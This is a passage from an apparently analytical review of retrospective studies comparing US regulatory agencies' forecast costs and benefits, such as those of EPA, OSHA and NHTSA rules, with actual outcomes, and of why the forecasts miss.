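Canada has very little evidence on whether agencies overestimate costs. The federal government publishes cost forecasts with its new regulations, but regulators do not collect data on their actual costs. Arros and Brownlee present four cases as overestimates, and only one, a rule limiting sulfur in gasoline, is Canadian.

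The cost of an appliance standard can be hard to isolate even when prices are public. Refrigerators and washing machines change in size and features from year to year, and their prices may fall because of better manufacturing or stronger competition. Dale and colleagues (2009) used hedonic regression, which estimates how much each feature of a product contributes to its price, to separate the effect of the US Department of Energy's efficiency standards from these other changes. They concluded that the department's cost forecasts had generally been too high.

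### Five EPA rules

The EPA's four case studies from 2014 cover five rules, because one covers two rules for pulp and paper mills. The first of those two, the Cluster Rule of 1998, limited toxic pollution of air and water. The EPA expected it to require $1.5 billion in capital spending. Morgan, Pasurka and Shadbegian (2014), in *Ex ante and ex post cost estimates of the Cluster Rule*, concluded that this was 30% to 100% too high, which implies actual spending of about $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion. Industry sources had forecast $2.6 billion to $3 billion, roughly two to four times the actual amount.

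Their evidence could exaggerate the EPA's error because the spending figures came from an industry survey that treated missing answers as zero. The companies that replied accounted for 84% to 94% of the country's wood-pulping capacity, so the survey probably missed some spending. But for 1988 to 1994, the years both surveys covered, its figures were about 15% higher than the Census Bureau's.

The second rule, issued in 2001, covered the mills' combustion equipment. The EPA's forecast was about 25% too high for capital spending and at least 200% too high for annual costs. The rule let a mill cut emissions wherever it was cheapest, as long as the mill as a whole met a limit. The EPA's forecast did not account for this option, which about a quarter of the mills used.

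The other three rules gave less definite results:

- **Methyl bromide.** The EPA probably overestimated what it would cost California strawberry growers to give up this soil fumigant, although the strawberry prices it had assumed were about right.
- **Locomotives.** In *Retrospective assessment of the costs of EPA's 1998 locomotive emission standards*, Kopits (2014) found that the initial cost per locomotive was higher than the EPA had forecast. The total cost was unclear, because railroads bought more new locomotives than expected and rebuilt fewer old ones.
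- **Arsenic in drinking water.** The researchers had too little information on costs to judge either way.

The measured error also depends on which forecast is compared with actual spending. The EPA's 1993 proposal for the Cluster Rule was stricter than the final rule, and the agency estimated that it would require almost $4 billion in capital spending. That was more than three times the actual spending, but most of the difference came from requirements that the EPA later dropped.

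Harrington and colleagues also had to choose between forecasts for CFCs. They used one from 1986, because it most influenced the American decision to sign the treaty limiting CFCs, and counted it as an overestimate. The EPA's revised analysis of 1988 had two scenarios, one roughly accurate and one too low. If they had used that analysis, they would have counted 11 overestimates instead of 12.

### The renewable fuel standard

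The best-documented large underestimate is for the EPA's 2010 renewable fuel rule, which required rising volumes of biofuel in the American fuel supply. Companies show compliance by holding tradable credits, and Lade and colleagues compared the prices of these credits with the EPA's cost estimate. Morgenstern reports that prices reached as much as 15 times the estimate (a gap of 1,400%) in both 2013 and 2014.

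Those prices were peaks, and credit prices give only an upper limit on the cost, but the average and median prices were also well above the EPA's estimate. Prices fell only after the agency announced it would reduce the required volumes.

The EPA had expected the ethanol requirement to save money. Fraas and colleagues explain that it used a single forecast of fuel prices, which implied that by 2022 gasoline would cost almost twice as much per gallon as ethanol at wholesale. In fact the two prices stayed close, with a small gap because ethanol contains less energy per gallon.

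The EPA also counted on large supplies of ethanol made from grasses and farm waste, but producers never made it on a commercial scale. Companies had to use more biodiesel and imported sugarcane ethanol instead. They also reached the blend wall, the limit on how much ethanol they may mix into ordinary gasoline. Lade and colleagues argued that the EPA's estimate would have been far higher if it had explicitly considered this limit.

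The rule is an exception to the pattern in older market schemes, whose costs agencies nearly always overestimated. Tradable credits let companies look for the cheapest way to comply, but they do little to lower costs if the cheap technology never becomes available.

Fraas and colleagues reviewed 13 EPA rules and republished the review in a journal as *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (2023). Their evidence suggests that the EPA overestimated some part of the cost for five rules and underestimated it for four. Those four covered renewable fuel, locomotives, vehicle inspections in Arizona and special gasoline blends in some regional markets. One forecast was roughly accurate at first, and the results for the other three rules are unclear. Fraas and colleagues thought this was too little evidence to say whether the EPA's forecasts are generally too high or too low.

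### Direction and size of the errors

Overestimates of total cost outnumber underestimates in nearly every survey, but the margin varies widely. It is widest for OSHA's 1970s rules and, for unit costs, the early market schemes. It is narrow in OMB's comparison and in the review by Fraas and colleagues, and Morgenstern found only a slight tendency to overestimate costs in the 34 comparisons he collected. Claims that actual costs are usually a half or a tenth of the forecast rest largely on industry's figures.

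This evidence is not enough to justify cutting every agency cost forecast by a fixed percentage. Halving them all would have made the forecasts for cotton dust and formaldehyde more accurate, but those for brake lights, locomotives and renewable fuel less accurate. A correction for a particular type of rule would be easier to defend, though each type has only a handful of cases.

The evidence on the size of the errors is more consistent. If a forecast counts as accurate when it is within 25% of the actual cost, only seven of the 25 unit-cost forecasts in the working paper by Harrington and colleagues were accurate, as were five of the 19 total-cost forecasts that they could judge. The figures for other samples are similar, at one in eight for the British rules and 12 in 40 for OMB's. Across these samples, about seven forecasts in ten missed by more than 25%.

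By this standard, an agency that expects the solvent filters to cost $20 million should probably give a range of about $5 million to $40 million. The lower end allows for an overestimate like the one for vinyl chloride, and the upper end for an underestimate like the one for brake lights. A proportionally similar range would still have been too narrow for the lead rule's capital costs or for biofuel credits at their peak.

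A rule that costs less than forecast is not always a better bargain, because it may also achieve less than forecast. Harrington and colleagues found that agencies had overestimated the total cost of 12 rules, and for six of them the agency had also overestimated how much pollution or exposure the rule would remove.

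## Do regulations deliver the benefits that were predicted?

Regulations have fallen short of predictions more often than they have exceeded them. Harrington and colleagues could compare predicted and actual cuts in pollution or exposure for 23 of their 25 rules. The agency had predicted too large a cut for nine rules, too small a cut for four and about the right one for ten. Wrong forecasts of the size of these cuts are quantity errors.

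Quantity errors can make a cost forecast look wrong even when the forecast cost per unit was right. Suppose 30 of the 100 solvent plants ignore the rule and never buy filters. The total cost is then $14 million instead of $20 million, and the agency appears to have overestimated it. But the total is lower because fewer plants complied, not because anyone found a cheaper way to comply. The rule removes only 5,250 units of daily emissions instead of 7,500, and each unit costs exactly what the agency forecast.

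Something similar happened with OSHA's 1978 lead rule. Companies spent far less than forecast, but OMB classed the cost forecast as too low. The engineering controls that OSHA had priced turned out not to be feasible in smelters, so OMB reasoned that their true cost was higher than OSHA had thought. OMB also classed the predicted benefits as too high.

### Which benefits researchers check

Researchers check a rule's physical effects about as often as its costs. OMB found later evidence on benefits for 39 of its 47 rules and on costs for 40. Of the 34 comparisons that Morgenstern collected, 22 are about benefits or effectiveness. Public databases record car crashes and toxic releases, but firms tend to keep their costs confidential. In a peer review of OMB's draft, Harrington (2005) expected most of the new information in a retrospective study to be about physical changes, such as the number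 of injuries.

Few studies estimate what those changes were worth. A retrospective study of the solvent rule might count hospital admissions, but it would normally reuse the agency's figure of $25,000 for each one, so it could not reveal an error in that figure. Even the rule's effect on admissions would be hard to measure if other rules affected the same patients. Harrington gives the example of the many Clean Air Act rules since 1990 that aim to reduce ozone or fine particles. An agency can hold the other rules constant in a forecast, but a researcher looking back has to separate their effects.

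The health benefits of the sulfur dioxide trading program depended on where power plants cut emissions, not only on how many tons they cut. OMB classed the predicted benefits of the program's first phase as accurate. For the second phase, Chan and colleagues estimated the health damage in dollars. Plants in the densely populated East had bought allowances from plants west of the Mississippi, so more people breathed the pollution. According to Morgenstern, the damage in 2002 was several billion dollars greater than if the plants had not traded. He counts this as an overestimate of benefits. However, the comparison covers only one year and is with a version of the program without trading, so it does not imply that the program did little good.

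Studies that compare all of a rule's benefits with its costs are rare. The Mercatus Center's *The Role of Retrospective Analysis and Review in Regulatory Policy*, written more than a year after President Obama's 2011 orders on reviewing rules, found very few studies with enough information to make that comparison. It named the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration as the most active evaluator, with 92 studies since 1973, but many of these cover only effectiveness. Harrington looked at two or three of the agency's studies and found no cost estimates.

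People outside government have trouble checking the predictions themselves. *Lack of Information Hinders Regulatory Review* (2022), from the think tank American Action Forum, examined 14 major rules from fiscal year 2012 to see whether outsiders could evaluate them. The original analyses often left out assumptions and data sources, and every rule had gaps in its data. Agencies had identified six of the 14 as affecting many small businesses, so the law required a review of those six within ten years. The think tank's researchers found a completed review for only one. The other recent work on past forecasts, a 2023 review by Fraas and colleagues, covers only costs.

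### The White House comparison of 47 rules

OMB's 2005 comparison is the best-known evidence that agencies exaggerate benefits. It included only rules with both a federal agency's forecast and a later estimate, made by academics or a government agency after the rule had been in force for several years. OMB used the same 25% test of accuracy as Harrington and colleagues. It also compared the predicted ratio of benefits to costs with the actual ratio, usually in physical terms such as lives saved per dollar. If the predicted ratio was too high, the rule delivered less benefit per dollar of cost than the agency had predicted.

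The table sorts OMB's results by agency. Each cell shows how many forecasts were too high, how many were accurate and how many were too low, followed by the number OMB could not judge, if any.

| | Rules | Benefits | Costs | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA | 13 | 11 / 1 / 0 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 4 / 6 | 11 / 2 / 0 |
| EPA, pesticides | 13 | 1 / 12 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 2 / 6 / 0 | 6 / 2 / 5 |
| EPA, other | 5 | 2 / 3 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 4 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 3 / 1 |
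| NHTSA | 8 | 5 / 1 / 2 / 0 | 3 / 3 / 2 / 0 | 4 / 1 / 3 |
| Department of Energy | 6 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 6 | 4 / 2 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 / 4 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 2 | 0 / 1 / 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 1 |
| **All** | **47** | **19 / 18 / 2 / 8** | **16 / 12 / 12 / 7** | **22 / 11 / 14** |

OMB concluded that agencies tend to overestimate both benefits and costs, but benefits significantly more. The pesticide cases make the benefit forecasts look more accurate than they were. If the EPA bans a pesticide on a crop, farmers stop using it on that crop, so a forecast of that reduction is almost certain to be right, even if health does not improve as predicted. Excluding the pesticide rules, 18 benefit forecasts were too high, six were accurate and two were too low.

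The finding on benefit-cost ratios is weaker, because half of the 22 overestimates come from OSHA. For the other agencies together, the predicted ratio was too high for 11 rules, accurate for nine and too low for 14. For 15 rules, OMB had no later evidence on either the benefits or the costs, and it assumed that the forecast it couldn't check was accurate. Without those rules, OMB's overall result is much the same, with 15 ratios too high, eight accurate and nine too low. But the result for agencies other than OSHA is close to even, with 11 too high, six accurate and nine too low.

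OMB acknowledged that the 47 rules were a convenience sample and that it did not know why researchers had picked them. Thirteen of the 18 EPA cases are pesticide restrictions, whose economic costs OMB describes as relatively small. The other five cover CFCs, sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, vehicle inspections and cleaner gasoline, which is too few to judge the EPA's record on the benefits of major rules. OMB called the agency's record on costs "excellent" because six forecasts were too high, six too low and six accurate. That split shows no bias in either direction, but two-thirds of the forecasts missed by more than 25%.

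Two of OMB's peer reviews, written before OMB added these counts, raised the more basic objection that neither the forecast nor the later figure is completely accurate. *An Analysis of the Eighth Government Report on the Costs and Benefits* (2005), by Hahn, Litan and Malik, welcomed the comparison but asked OMB to explain this. Harrington disliked the word "validation" for the same reason. He added that a forecast might differ from the result because the agency had meant it as an upper limit, or had never updated it after changing the proposed rule. OMB accepted these points in its final report. Harrington still found the finished comparison problematic in *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006), though less so than a contemporary estimate that federal regulation cost $1 trillion.

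Some of the verdicts depend on judgment. After the EPA banned the weedkiller dinoseb, it let peanut farmers use a cheaper substitute, paraquat. Harrington and colleagues inferred that the ban cost less than forecast, but OMB later decided that it cost more, because paraquat was less effective and nobody had estimated the lost crops.

The two teams also disagree about the overall pattern. Harrington and colleagues found that errors in unit costs were split about evenly between overestimates and underestimates, which would mean that forecasts did not tend to make rules look more cost-effective than they were. OMB attributes the difference partly to its choice of cases. It left out nine rules from the other team's expanded sample because no US federal agency had made the forecast, and seven of the nine had turned out to be more cost-effective than predicted.

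### Workplace safety

OSHA has the worst record on benefits in OMB's sample. Six of its 13 cases come from a 2004 study by Seong and Mendeloff, *Assessing the Accuracy of OSHA's Projected Benefits of New Safety Standards*. According to OMB's summary, they found the following:

| Rule | Predicted benefits compared with later estimate |
|---|---|
| Confined spaces, 1993 | 2 times too high |
| Electrical work practices, 1990 | At least 5 times too high |
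| Process safety management, 1991 | 10 times too high |
| Electric power generation, 1994 | No benefit found |
| Logging, 1994 | No benefit found |
| Scaffolds in construction, 1996 | No benefit found |

A finding of no benefit is somewhat uncertain, since a modest reduction in accidents can be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between years. But chance is unlikely to explain six large overestimates and no underestimates. Nobody had checked the costs of these rules, so OMB's conclusion that all six were worse bargains than predicted depends on OSHA having forecast the costs correctly. If the rules cost much less than forecast, some of the first three might have been nearly as good a bargain as OSHA had predicted, but lower costs would not make a rule with no benefit worthwhile.

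OSHA's health rules did little better. OSHA overestimated the benefits of limiting formaldehyde in foundries by at least a factor of ten, because its estimate of the cancer risk was too high. Foundries found a substitute that halved the cost of complying, but the rule's benefit-cost ratio was still at most a fifth of the forecast.

### Nine more case studies

In nine case studies from Resources for the Future, Morgenstern counts 10 benefit forecasts that were too high, six that were too low and six that were accurate. Of the cost forecasts, 10 were too high, two were too low and none was accurate. He describes this as a slight tendency to overestimate both benefits and costs.

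"Slight" is a reasonable word despite the ten cost overestimates against two underestimates, because the comparisons are not independent. Five of the ten overestimates come from one study of appliance standards, and four come from one study of sewage plant loans in four states. The benefit comparisons are not independent either. Five of the ten overestimates concern toxic pollution from paper mills, and five of the six underestimates come from the appliance study. Morgenstern says the cases are too few and too varied for statistical inference.

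### Paper mills and vehicle inspections

The EPA's 1998 Cluster Rule for paper mills is the most detailed case, because researchers have measured several of its effects separately. The rule required 155 mills to cut toxic air pollution and 96 of those to cut toxic discharges to water as well. Gray and Shadbegian (2015), in *Multimedia Pollution Regulation and Environmental Performance*, used data on about 150 mills from 1991 to 2009, with pulping mills outside the rule as the comparison group. These are their results for mills that had to meet both sets of requirements:

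| Pollutant | Predicted cut | Measured cut |
|---|---|---|
| Chloroform | 99% | 99% to air, 96% to water |
| Toxic air pollutants | 59% | 17–30% |
| Volatile organic compounds | 49% | 36–58% |
| Particulates | 37% | No significant change |

The ranges come from two statistical models. The lower figures come from comparing each mill with its own past, and the higher ones from comparing different mills after adjusting for features such as size and age. The lower figures are probably more reliable, because lasting differences between mills cannot distort them. At mills that faced only the air requirements, volatile compounds fell by 15% or 52%, depending on the model, and the change in toxic air pollutants was not statistically significant. Morgenstern summarizes the cut in volatile compounds as about half of what the EPA predicted.

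The accurate chloroform forecast is less impressive than it looks, because much of the fall in chloroform came before the air requirements took effect in 2001. Mills were already under pressure over dioxin, a highly toxic by-product of bleaching with chlorine, and 36 states had adopted dioxin standards by 1991. The mills' dioxin discharges fell from 70 grams a year in 1992 to 15 grams in 1995, a much larger drop than the 11 grams that the EPA expected from the rule. Gray and Shadbegian could not test the EPA's dioxin forecast, because the public database did not include dioxin until 2000. They suggest that the rule may mainly have forced slower mills to catch up. However, some mills may have acted early because they knew the rule was coming, in which case the rule caused part of the earlier reductions.

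The rule also cost less than forecast. By Morgan and colleagues' figures, the mills' capital spending was between half and three-quarters of the predicted amount. The mills achieved at most about half of the predicted percentage cut in toxic air pollutants, but nearly all of the predicted cut in chloroform. Whether the rule was better or worse value than the EPA expected therefore depends on how much each pollutant matters.

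Vehicle inspections are a simpler case. Owners must repair cars that fail an emissions test, so the benefit depends on how much the repairs reduce emissions. The repairs reduced emissions far less than the EPA had forecast for its 1992 rule. OMB judged the cost forecast accurate, so a review of total cost alone would have missed this error. But it judged the forecast benefit-cost ratio 2.9 times too high, which implies that the inspections removed roughly a third of the predicted pollution.

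### Rules that did better than predicted

Only two rules in OMB's sample had larger benefits than forecast, and both came from NHTSA. The agency's 1991 rule requiring stronger side doors on light trucks had about twice the predicted benefits, and its 1992 rule requiring reflective tape on heavy trucks had two to three times the predicted benefits. Both rules cost about as much as expected. Rear-seat shoulder belts were also more cost-effective than predicted, because they worked about as well as the agency had expected at about half the predicted cost.

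OMB considered NHTSA's forecasts the most accurate of any agency's. But NHTSA itself carried out the later evaluation in six of its eight cases, including both of the rules with larger benefits. Even so, its evaluation of the third brake light implied that the original benefit forecast was eight times too high.

Outside road safety, Morgenstern lists larger benefits than forecast for the EPA's limits on toxic air pollution from printing and publishing, and for efficiency standards on five types of appliance. The appliance results are doubtful because the researchers reused the Department of Energy's baseline and relied heavily on laboratory tests from *Consumer Reports*, which could miss problems in everyday use. The researchers found that quality had not suffered except in front-loading washing machines, and a nationwide legal settlement later compensated owners of those machines for mold.

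### What the errors mean for net benefits

Suppose an agency's forecast of benefits is b times the actual figure, and its forecast of costs is c times the actual figure. Then

actual benefit-cost ratio = forecast ratio × c / b.

If forecasts of costs and benefits are too high by the same factor, their ratio is right, but the net benefit is too high by that factor. This happened when NHTSA changed its bumper standard in 1982. The agency expected cheaper bumpers to save money but increase collision damage, and it overestimated both effects about twofold. The change was still worthwhile, but its net benefit was $8 per car instead of the predicted $15.

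Even if a forecast exaggerates benefits more than costs, the rule is still worth having as long as the forecast ratio of benefits to costs was greater than b / c, where b and c are the forecast benefits and costs divided by the actual ones. For driver airbags, OMB puts that threshold at 2.4, and a later study found that airbags were still a relatively good investment. John Graham, who co-wrote the study, was running OIRA when OMB cited it. For the third brake light, the threshold was 16, because the agency had also underestimated the cost by half, but OMB still considered the light very cost-effective. OMB argues from such cases that large errors often would not have changed the decision.

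That argument fails for rules with a narrow margin. At the 3% discount rate, the solvent rule has predicted benefits of $21.2 million and costs of $20 million, so its costs would exceed its benefits if the benefits were overestimated by more than about 6%. Many real rules are also close enough to be in doubt. Hahn and colleagues examined the agencies' forecasts for 111 major rules from October 1992 to September 2004. Benefits exceeded costs for 88 rules at the middle of each range, for 96 with the highest benefits and lowest costs, and for 68 with the lowest benefits and highest costs. For 28 rules, therefore, whether benefits exceeded costs depended on which of the agency's own figures was right. Errors as large as those in the retrospective studies would probably put more rules in doubt.

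The same uncertainty affects the government's totals. OMB added up the forecasts for 88 major rules from the decade to September 2004 and reported annual benefits of $70 billion to $277 billion and annual costs of $35 billion to $39 billion. If costs were as predicted but benefits were half the forecast, the low estimate of benefits would be about $35 billion, leaving no clear gain, while the high estimate would still be more than three times the costs. A large share of the forecast benefits comes from a handful of EPA rules on fine particles, none of which was among the 47 rules OMB checked.

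## Why do the estimates miss?

Most errors in cost and benefit estimates have one of three causes. Analysts can't know some facts when they make the forecast, such as the price of a technology that isn't yet on the market. They miss other things because of how they build the analysis. The process of writing a rule also biases cost estimates, usually upward. A single forecast often contains several of these errors, which can partly cancel out.

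The review of 13 EPA rules by Fraas and colleagues is the most systematic attempt to trace the causes. Firms complied with 10 of the 13 rules in ways the EPA had not expected. The researchers could suggest reasons for nine of those, which is probably the source of the "nearly 70 percent" in their abstract. The table lists the causes they found for differences between forecast and actual costs. "Car coatings" is a 2004 rule on toxic emissions from painting vehicles in factories.

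| Cause | Number of rules | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete baseline | 8 | Nitrogen oxides, methyl bromide, car coatings, sulfur dioxide, renewable fuel, locomotives, vehicle inspections, Cluster Rule |
| Misjudged technological change | 6 | Renewable fuel, car coatings, methyl bromide, arsenic, locomotives, sulfur dioxide |
| Engineering model that ignored firms' behavior | 4 | Arsenic, locomotives, Cluster Rule, nitrogen oxides |
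| Later changes to the rule | 4 | Locomotives, CFCs, renewable fuel, vehicle inspections |
| Ownership or competition in the industry ignored | 3 | Car coatings, sulfur dioxide, regional gasoline blends |
| Transition problems ignored | 3 | Car coatings, methyl bromide, renewable fuel |
| Trading or averaging options misjudged | 2 | Sulfur dioxide, second paper-mill rule |
| Cause unknown | 9 | Nitrogen oxides, car coatings, lead in gasoline, CFCs, arsenic, Cluster Rule, locomotives, methyl bromide, vehicle inspections |

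These counts measure how often a cause turned up, not how much of the error it explains. Even the direction of the effect is often unclear. The researchers could tell for only three rules whether the unexpected compliance strategies raised or lowered costs. The strategies raised the cost of the renewable fuel rule and lowered the cost of the car coatings rule and the second paper-mill rule.

### What analysts could not know

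New technology usually makes a cost forecast too high, because agencies price existing equipment and firms then find something cheaper. The sulfur dioxide program is the best-known case. Power plants could comply by installing scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from the exhaust, or by burning lower-sulfur coal, and analysts underestimated both options.

According to Harrington and colleagues, the forecasts assumed that scrubbers would remove 80% to 85% of the sulfur dioxide and run about 85% of the time. In practice, scrubbers typically removed about 95% and ran more than 95% of the time. For a plant that kept burning the same coal while its scrubber was down, these figures imply a cut of about 90% over a year, compared with about 70% under the forecast assumptions.

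Older boilers could also burn much more low-sulfur coal than analysts had expected. The forecasts assumed a blend of 5% low-sulfur and 95% high-sulfur coal. The trading system rewarded plants for experimenting with the blend, and after minor modifications some reached 40% low-sulfur coal. If low-sulfur coal contained a quarter as much sulfur, a 5% share would cut a boiler's emissions by about 4%, and a 40% share would cut them by 30%, without a scrubber.

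The forecasts also had the wrong baseline. Railroad deregulation had made it cheaper to haul low-sulfur coal from the West, so many plants would have switched to it even without the program. Dallas Burtraw, an economist at Resources for the Future, estimated that deregulation and other unrelated changes would have cut emissions by about two million tons. The forecasts included those tons in the cuts the program would have to make and pay for.

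Even so, the forecast of total cost for the program's first phase was about right. Fraas and colleagues put the actual cost at $700 million to $900 million a year in 1995 and 1996, compared with an EPA forecast of $700 million to $1.5 billion. Each ton cost less to remove than expected, but plants spent heavily on scrubbers and cut emissions further than they had to, saving the spare allowances for later. Some surprises also raised costs. Companies traded with each other less than expected, so some plants removed tons that others could have removed for less. Railroads charged higher prices for low-sulfur coal where a power plant had no other supplier.

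In 1990, the consulting firm ICF predicted that the second phase, which began in 2000, would cost $1.6 billion to $5.3 billion a year by 2010. Carlson and colleagues later estimated $1.0 billion. Their figure was also a forecast, but they made it after several years of experience with the program.

The cost of phasing out CFCs depended on a substitute, the refrigerant HFC-134a, that had no commercial production process when analysts estimated the cost in 1986. They did not expect it to replace the CFC in cooling equipment, but from 1991 most new American cars had it in their air conditioners. *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (Hammitt, 2000) compared the forecasts with later market prices. The 1986 forecast was much too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12, whose users switched largely to new compounds, and slightly too low for CFC-113, a solvent whose users relied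 more on other solvents and on changes to their production methods.

The EPA's 1988 forecast, by contrast, appears to have been too low. The agency had estimated the cost of cuts of 40% by 1994 and 70% by 1998, but amendments to the treaty brought the deadlines forward, and the cuts came by 1990 and 1993. Companies therefore had to act before some of the cheaper technologies were ready. When industry protests delay a rule, firms instead gain time to find cheaper methods, and a forecast that would have been right for an immediate start can look too high.

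Some innovations are simple. Harrington and colleagues give the example of a 1970s limit on hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical, in cattle. Officials expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers found ways to reduce the contamination and had to destroy only three. Forecasts can also be too low when new technology falls short of expectations. OSHA expected new smelting processes to help companies meet its 1978 lead rule, but the only American smelter using one of them went bankrupt in the mid-1980s.

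Unexpected changes in fuel prices can make a cost forecast too low or too high. The EPA's locomotive standards made engines somewhat less fuel-efficient, so the cost of the standards depended on the price of diesel. That price rose far above what the EPA had assumed, which probably made each locomotive cost more to run than forecast.

### Injuries that fell without the ergonomics rule

If the baseline overstates pollution or injuries, analysts will overestimate what a rule achieves, and often what it costs. All the baseline errors that Harrington and colleagues found were overestimates, though underestimates are also possible.

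OSHA's ergonomics rule is an unusually clear case because it never took effect. OSHA issued the rule in November 2000 to reduce musculoskeletal disorders, such as back injuries from lifting and wrist injuries from repetitive work, and Congress repealed it in March 2001. According to the 2005 report from the White House budget office, OSHA had forecast that annual cases would fall from 647,344 to 517,344 after ten years of compliance, a drop of 130,000. By 2003, without the rule, they had fallen by about 212,000, to 435,180.

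Part of that drop may be due to OSHA's 2002 change to the definition of an injury that employers had to record. For example, a cut that needed only a butterfly bandage no longer counted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Recordkeeping Requirements* (2004) warns against comparing the 2002 figures with those for earlier years. However, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health's *Musculoskeletal Disorders* gives 522,528 cases for 2001, before the change. That was already within about 5,000 of OSHA's ten-year forecast.

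OSHA's starting figure was also out of date. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Musculoskeletal disorders incidence rates and median days away from work* gives the number of cases per 10,000 full-time workers:

| Year | Cases per 10,000 full-time workers |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 102.5 |
| 1996 | 77.0 |
| 2000 | 62.9 |
| 2001 | 57.5 |
| 2003 | 49.6 |
| 2010 | 32.8 |

A total of 647,344 cases fits the rate for about 1996, not the one for 2000. The rate had also been falling by about 6% a year since 1992. An analyst in 2000 who assumed that this would continue would have forecast about 34 cases per 10,000 workers for 2010, close to the actual 32.8. At that forecast rate, a workforce the size of the one in 2001 would have about 310,000 cases a year without the rule, far fewer than OSHA had forecast with it. The close match with the actual rate is partly luck, since the definitions changed along the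 way, but OSHA could have seen the trend.

The White House comparison covers only some of the disorders OSHA expected to prevent. OSHA (2000) expected the rule to prevent 4.6 million disorders in ten years, while a drop of 130,000 cases a year would add up to at most 1.3 million. The larger figure presumably includes disorders that did not keep anyone off work.

The White House report goes too far when it also concludes that the evidence is "strongly suggestive" that the rule would have been counterproductive. Many of the injuries would have disappeared anyway, so OSHA probably overstated the benefits, but the rule might still have made injuries fall faster.

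### How agencies build the analysis

Agencies usually estimate costs with an engineering model. They choose equipment, work out what it costs to install and run, and assume nothing else at the plant changes. This tends to make the forecast too high, because a firm that departs from the agency's plan usually does so to save money. After the Cluster Rule, for instance, some paper mills made less bleached paper, so they needed less equipment to control the pollution from bleaching and their capital costs fell. Nobody has measured what the change in products cost them.

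The EPA also misjudged how railroads would respond. Fraas and colleagues report that it expected railroads to rebuild most of their long-distance locomotives to meet the new standards within ten years, but they rebuilt only 6%. The railroads may have put off expensive rebuilding and accepted higher running costs.

Even when firms install equipment, the agency may predict the wrong kind. For its 1998 rule on nitrogen oxides, the EPA expected two-thirds of the controlled capacity at power plants to use selective noncatalytic reduction. It expected about 30% to use selective catalytic reduction, which relies on a catalyst and costs more to install. The catalytic method dominated instead, and the noncatalytic method accounted for less than 10%. The studies do not fully explain why, but they find that state electricity regulation affected the choice. Where regulators set a utility's prices, the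 utility could recover the cost of new equipment from its customers, so it had less reason to avoid expensive equipment. Such errors can make a forecast of capital spending too low.

The EPA analyzed car coatings as if each factory made its own decisions. In practice, car companies negotiated with paint suppliers for many factories at once. The companies switched to low-emission paint, which was much cheaper than the exhaust treatment the EPA had expected most factories to install. Fewer factories than expected also had to comply, partly because some had closed for other reasons. Fraas and colleagues conclude that the EPA probably overestimated both the unit cost and total cost.

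Omitted costs make forecasts too low. When the EPA required cleaner gasoline in some regions, it estimated what refiners would spend to make the fuel. It did not analyze isolated markets with few refiners, where the lack of competition pushed prices up further. Some of the extra money drivers paid was only a transfer to refiners, so not all of it was a cost to society. Agencies also tend to analyze a rule's effects after everyone has adapted, which leaves out problems during the transition. For example, some California strawberry growers ran into new plant diseases after they gave up the pesticide methyl bromide.

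Old or inaccurate data usually make cost forecasts too high, because the data don't reflect improvements firms have already made. A consultant estimating the cost of OSHA's 1972 asbestos rule assumed workers were breathing in far more asbestos than they were, which doubled the estimate. Harrington and colleagues report that an independent academic corrected this error in 1974 and put the cost at $75 million a year. A retrospective study in 1980 found that figure about right.

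Agencies also tend to assume that everyone will obey the rule. OSHA's consultant expected three steel companies to spend about $91 million to comply with its 1970s rule on coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking. A later survey found that they had spent only $5 million to $7 million, largely because they had not fully complied. For both this rule and OSHA's lead rule, Harrington and colleagues classify the unit cost as underestimated and the total cost as overestimated.

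### How the rulemaking process raises cost estimates

Pollution laws often require the EPA to set limits that an available technology can meet. The agency identifies such a technology and estimates its cost, but firms may comply in any way they like. They will use the agency's technology only if they can find nothing cheaper, so the estimate is closer to a maximum than to an average. Suppose half of the 100 solvent plants switch to a water-based cleaner that costs $50,000, and the rest buy the $200,000 filters. The total cost is $12.5 million instead of the estimated $20 million, even though the agency priced the filters correctly.

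Agencies sometimes estimate the maximum cost on purpose. Staff who wrote the EPA's limits on industrial wastewater told Harrington and colleagues that this was their normal practice. An agency that expects a lawsuit has reason to estimate high, because an underestimate could weaken its case. If a rule's benefits are far larger than its costs, refining a high cost estimate may not seem worth the effort.

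Most cost data come, directly or indirectly, from the industry that the agency wants to regulate. For the Cluster Rule, the EPA asked the paper industry's trade association for help. Consultants working for the agency often hire former industry employees. Firms have a reason to exaggerate, but even honest firms can give figures that are too high. A company will probably quote the price of standard equipment rather than pay engineers to find a cheaper way to meet a rule that might never be issued.

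Industry does not always gain from a high estimate, though. DuPont held patents on several promising substitutes for CFCs and may have expected to gain customers from the phase-out. Firms' incentives also depend on the type of rule. They have reason to understate their costs under a pollution fee, because the government may then think a low fee will be enough, but to exaggerate them under tradable permits, in the hope that the government will issue more permits.

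Agencies often make a rule cheaper between the proposal and the final version. Morgenstern and Landy found cost-saving changes in all 12 rules they studied in 1997. Agencies make some changes only days before publication, often without involving their economists, and may not update the cost estimate. If the final solvent rule exempted 20 plants but the analysis still covered 100, the forecast would be $4 million too high. Harrington and colleagues think final estimates leave out many late changes, but their evidence is anecdotal and they knew of no formal study. The White House budget office has said it expects agencies to update the analysis to match the final rule.

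Changes to a policy after its estimate is published cause errors that no update to the original analysis could have prevented. The EPA estimated the cost of its 1992 vehicle inspection rule for 56 million vehicles and expected states to test them at central stations. In 1995, Congress stopped the agency from requiring central stations, and only a few states had introduced the planned test by 1999.

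Outside criticism also tends to raise cost estimates. The firms that will have to pay are likely to complain if an agency's figure is far too low, but nobody has as strong a reason to object if it is far too high. A study of the EPA's wastewater limits from 1972 to 1978 found that industry submitted most of the comments and nearly all of those on costs. Environmental groups commented less often and in more general terms. As the EPA revised its drafts, it loosened the limits and raised the cost estimates.

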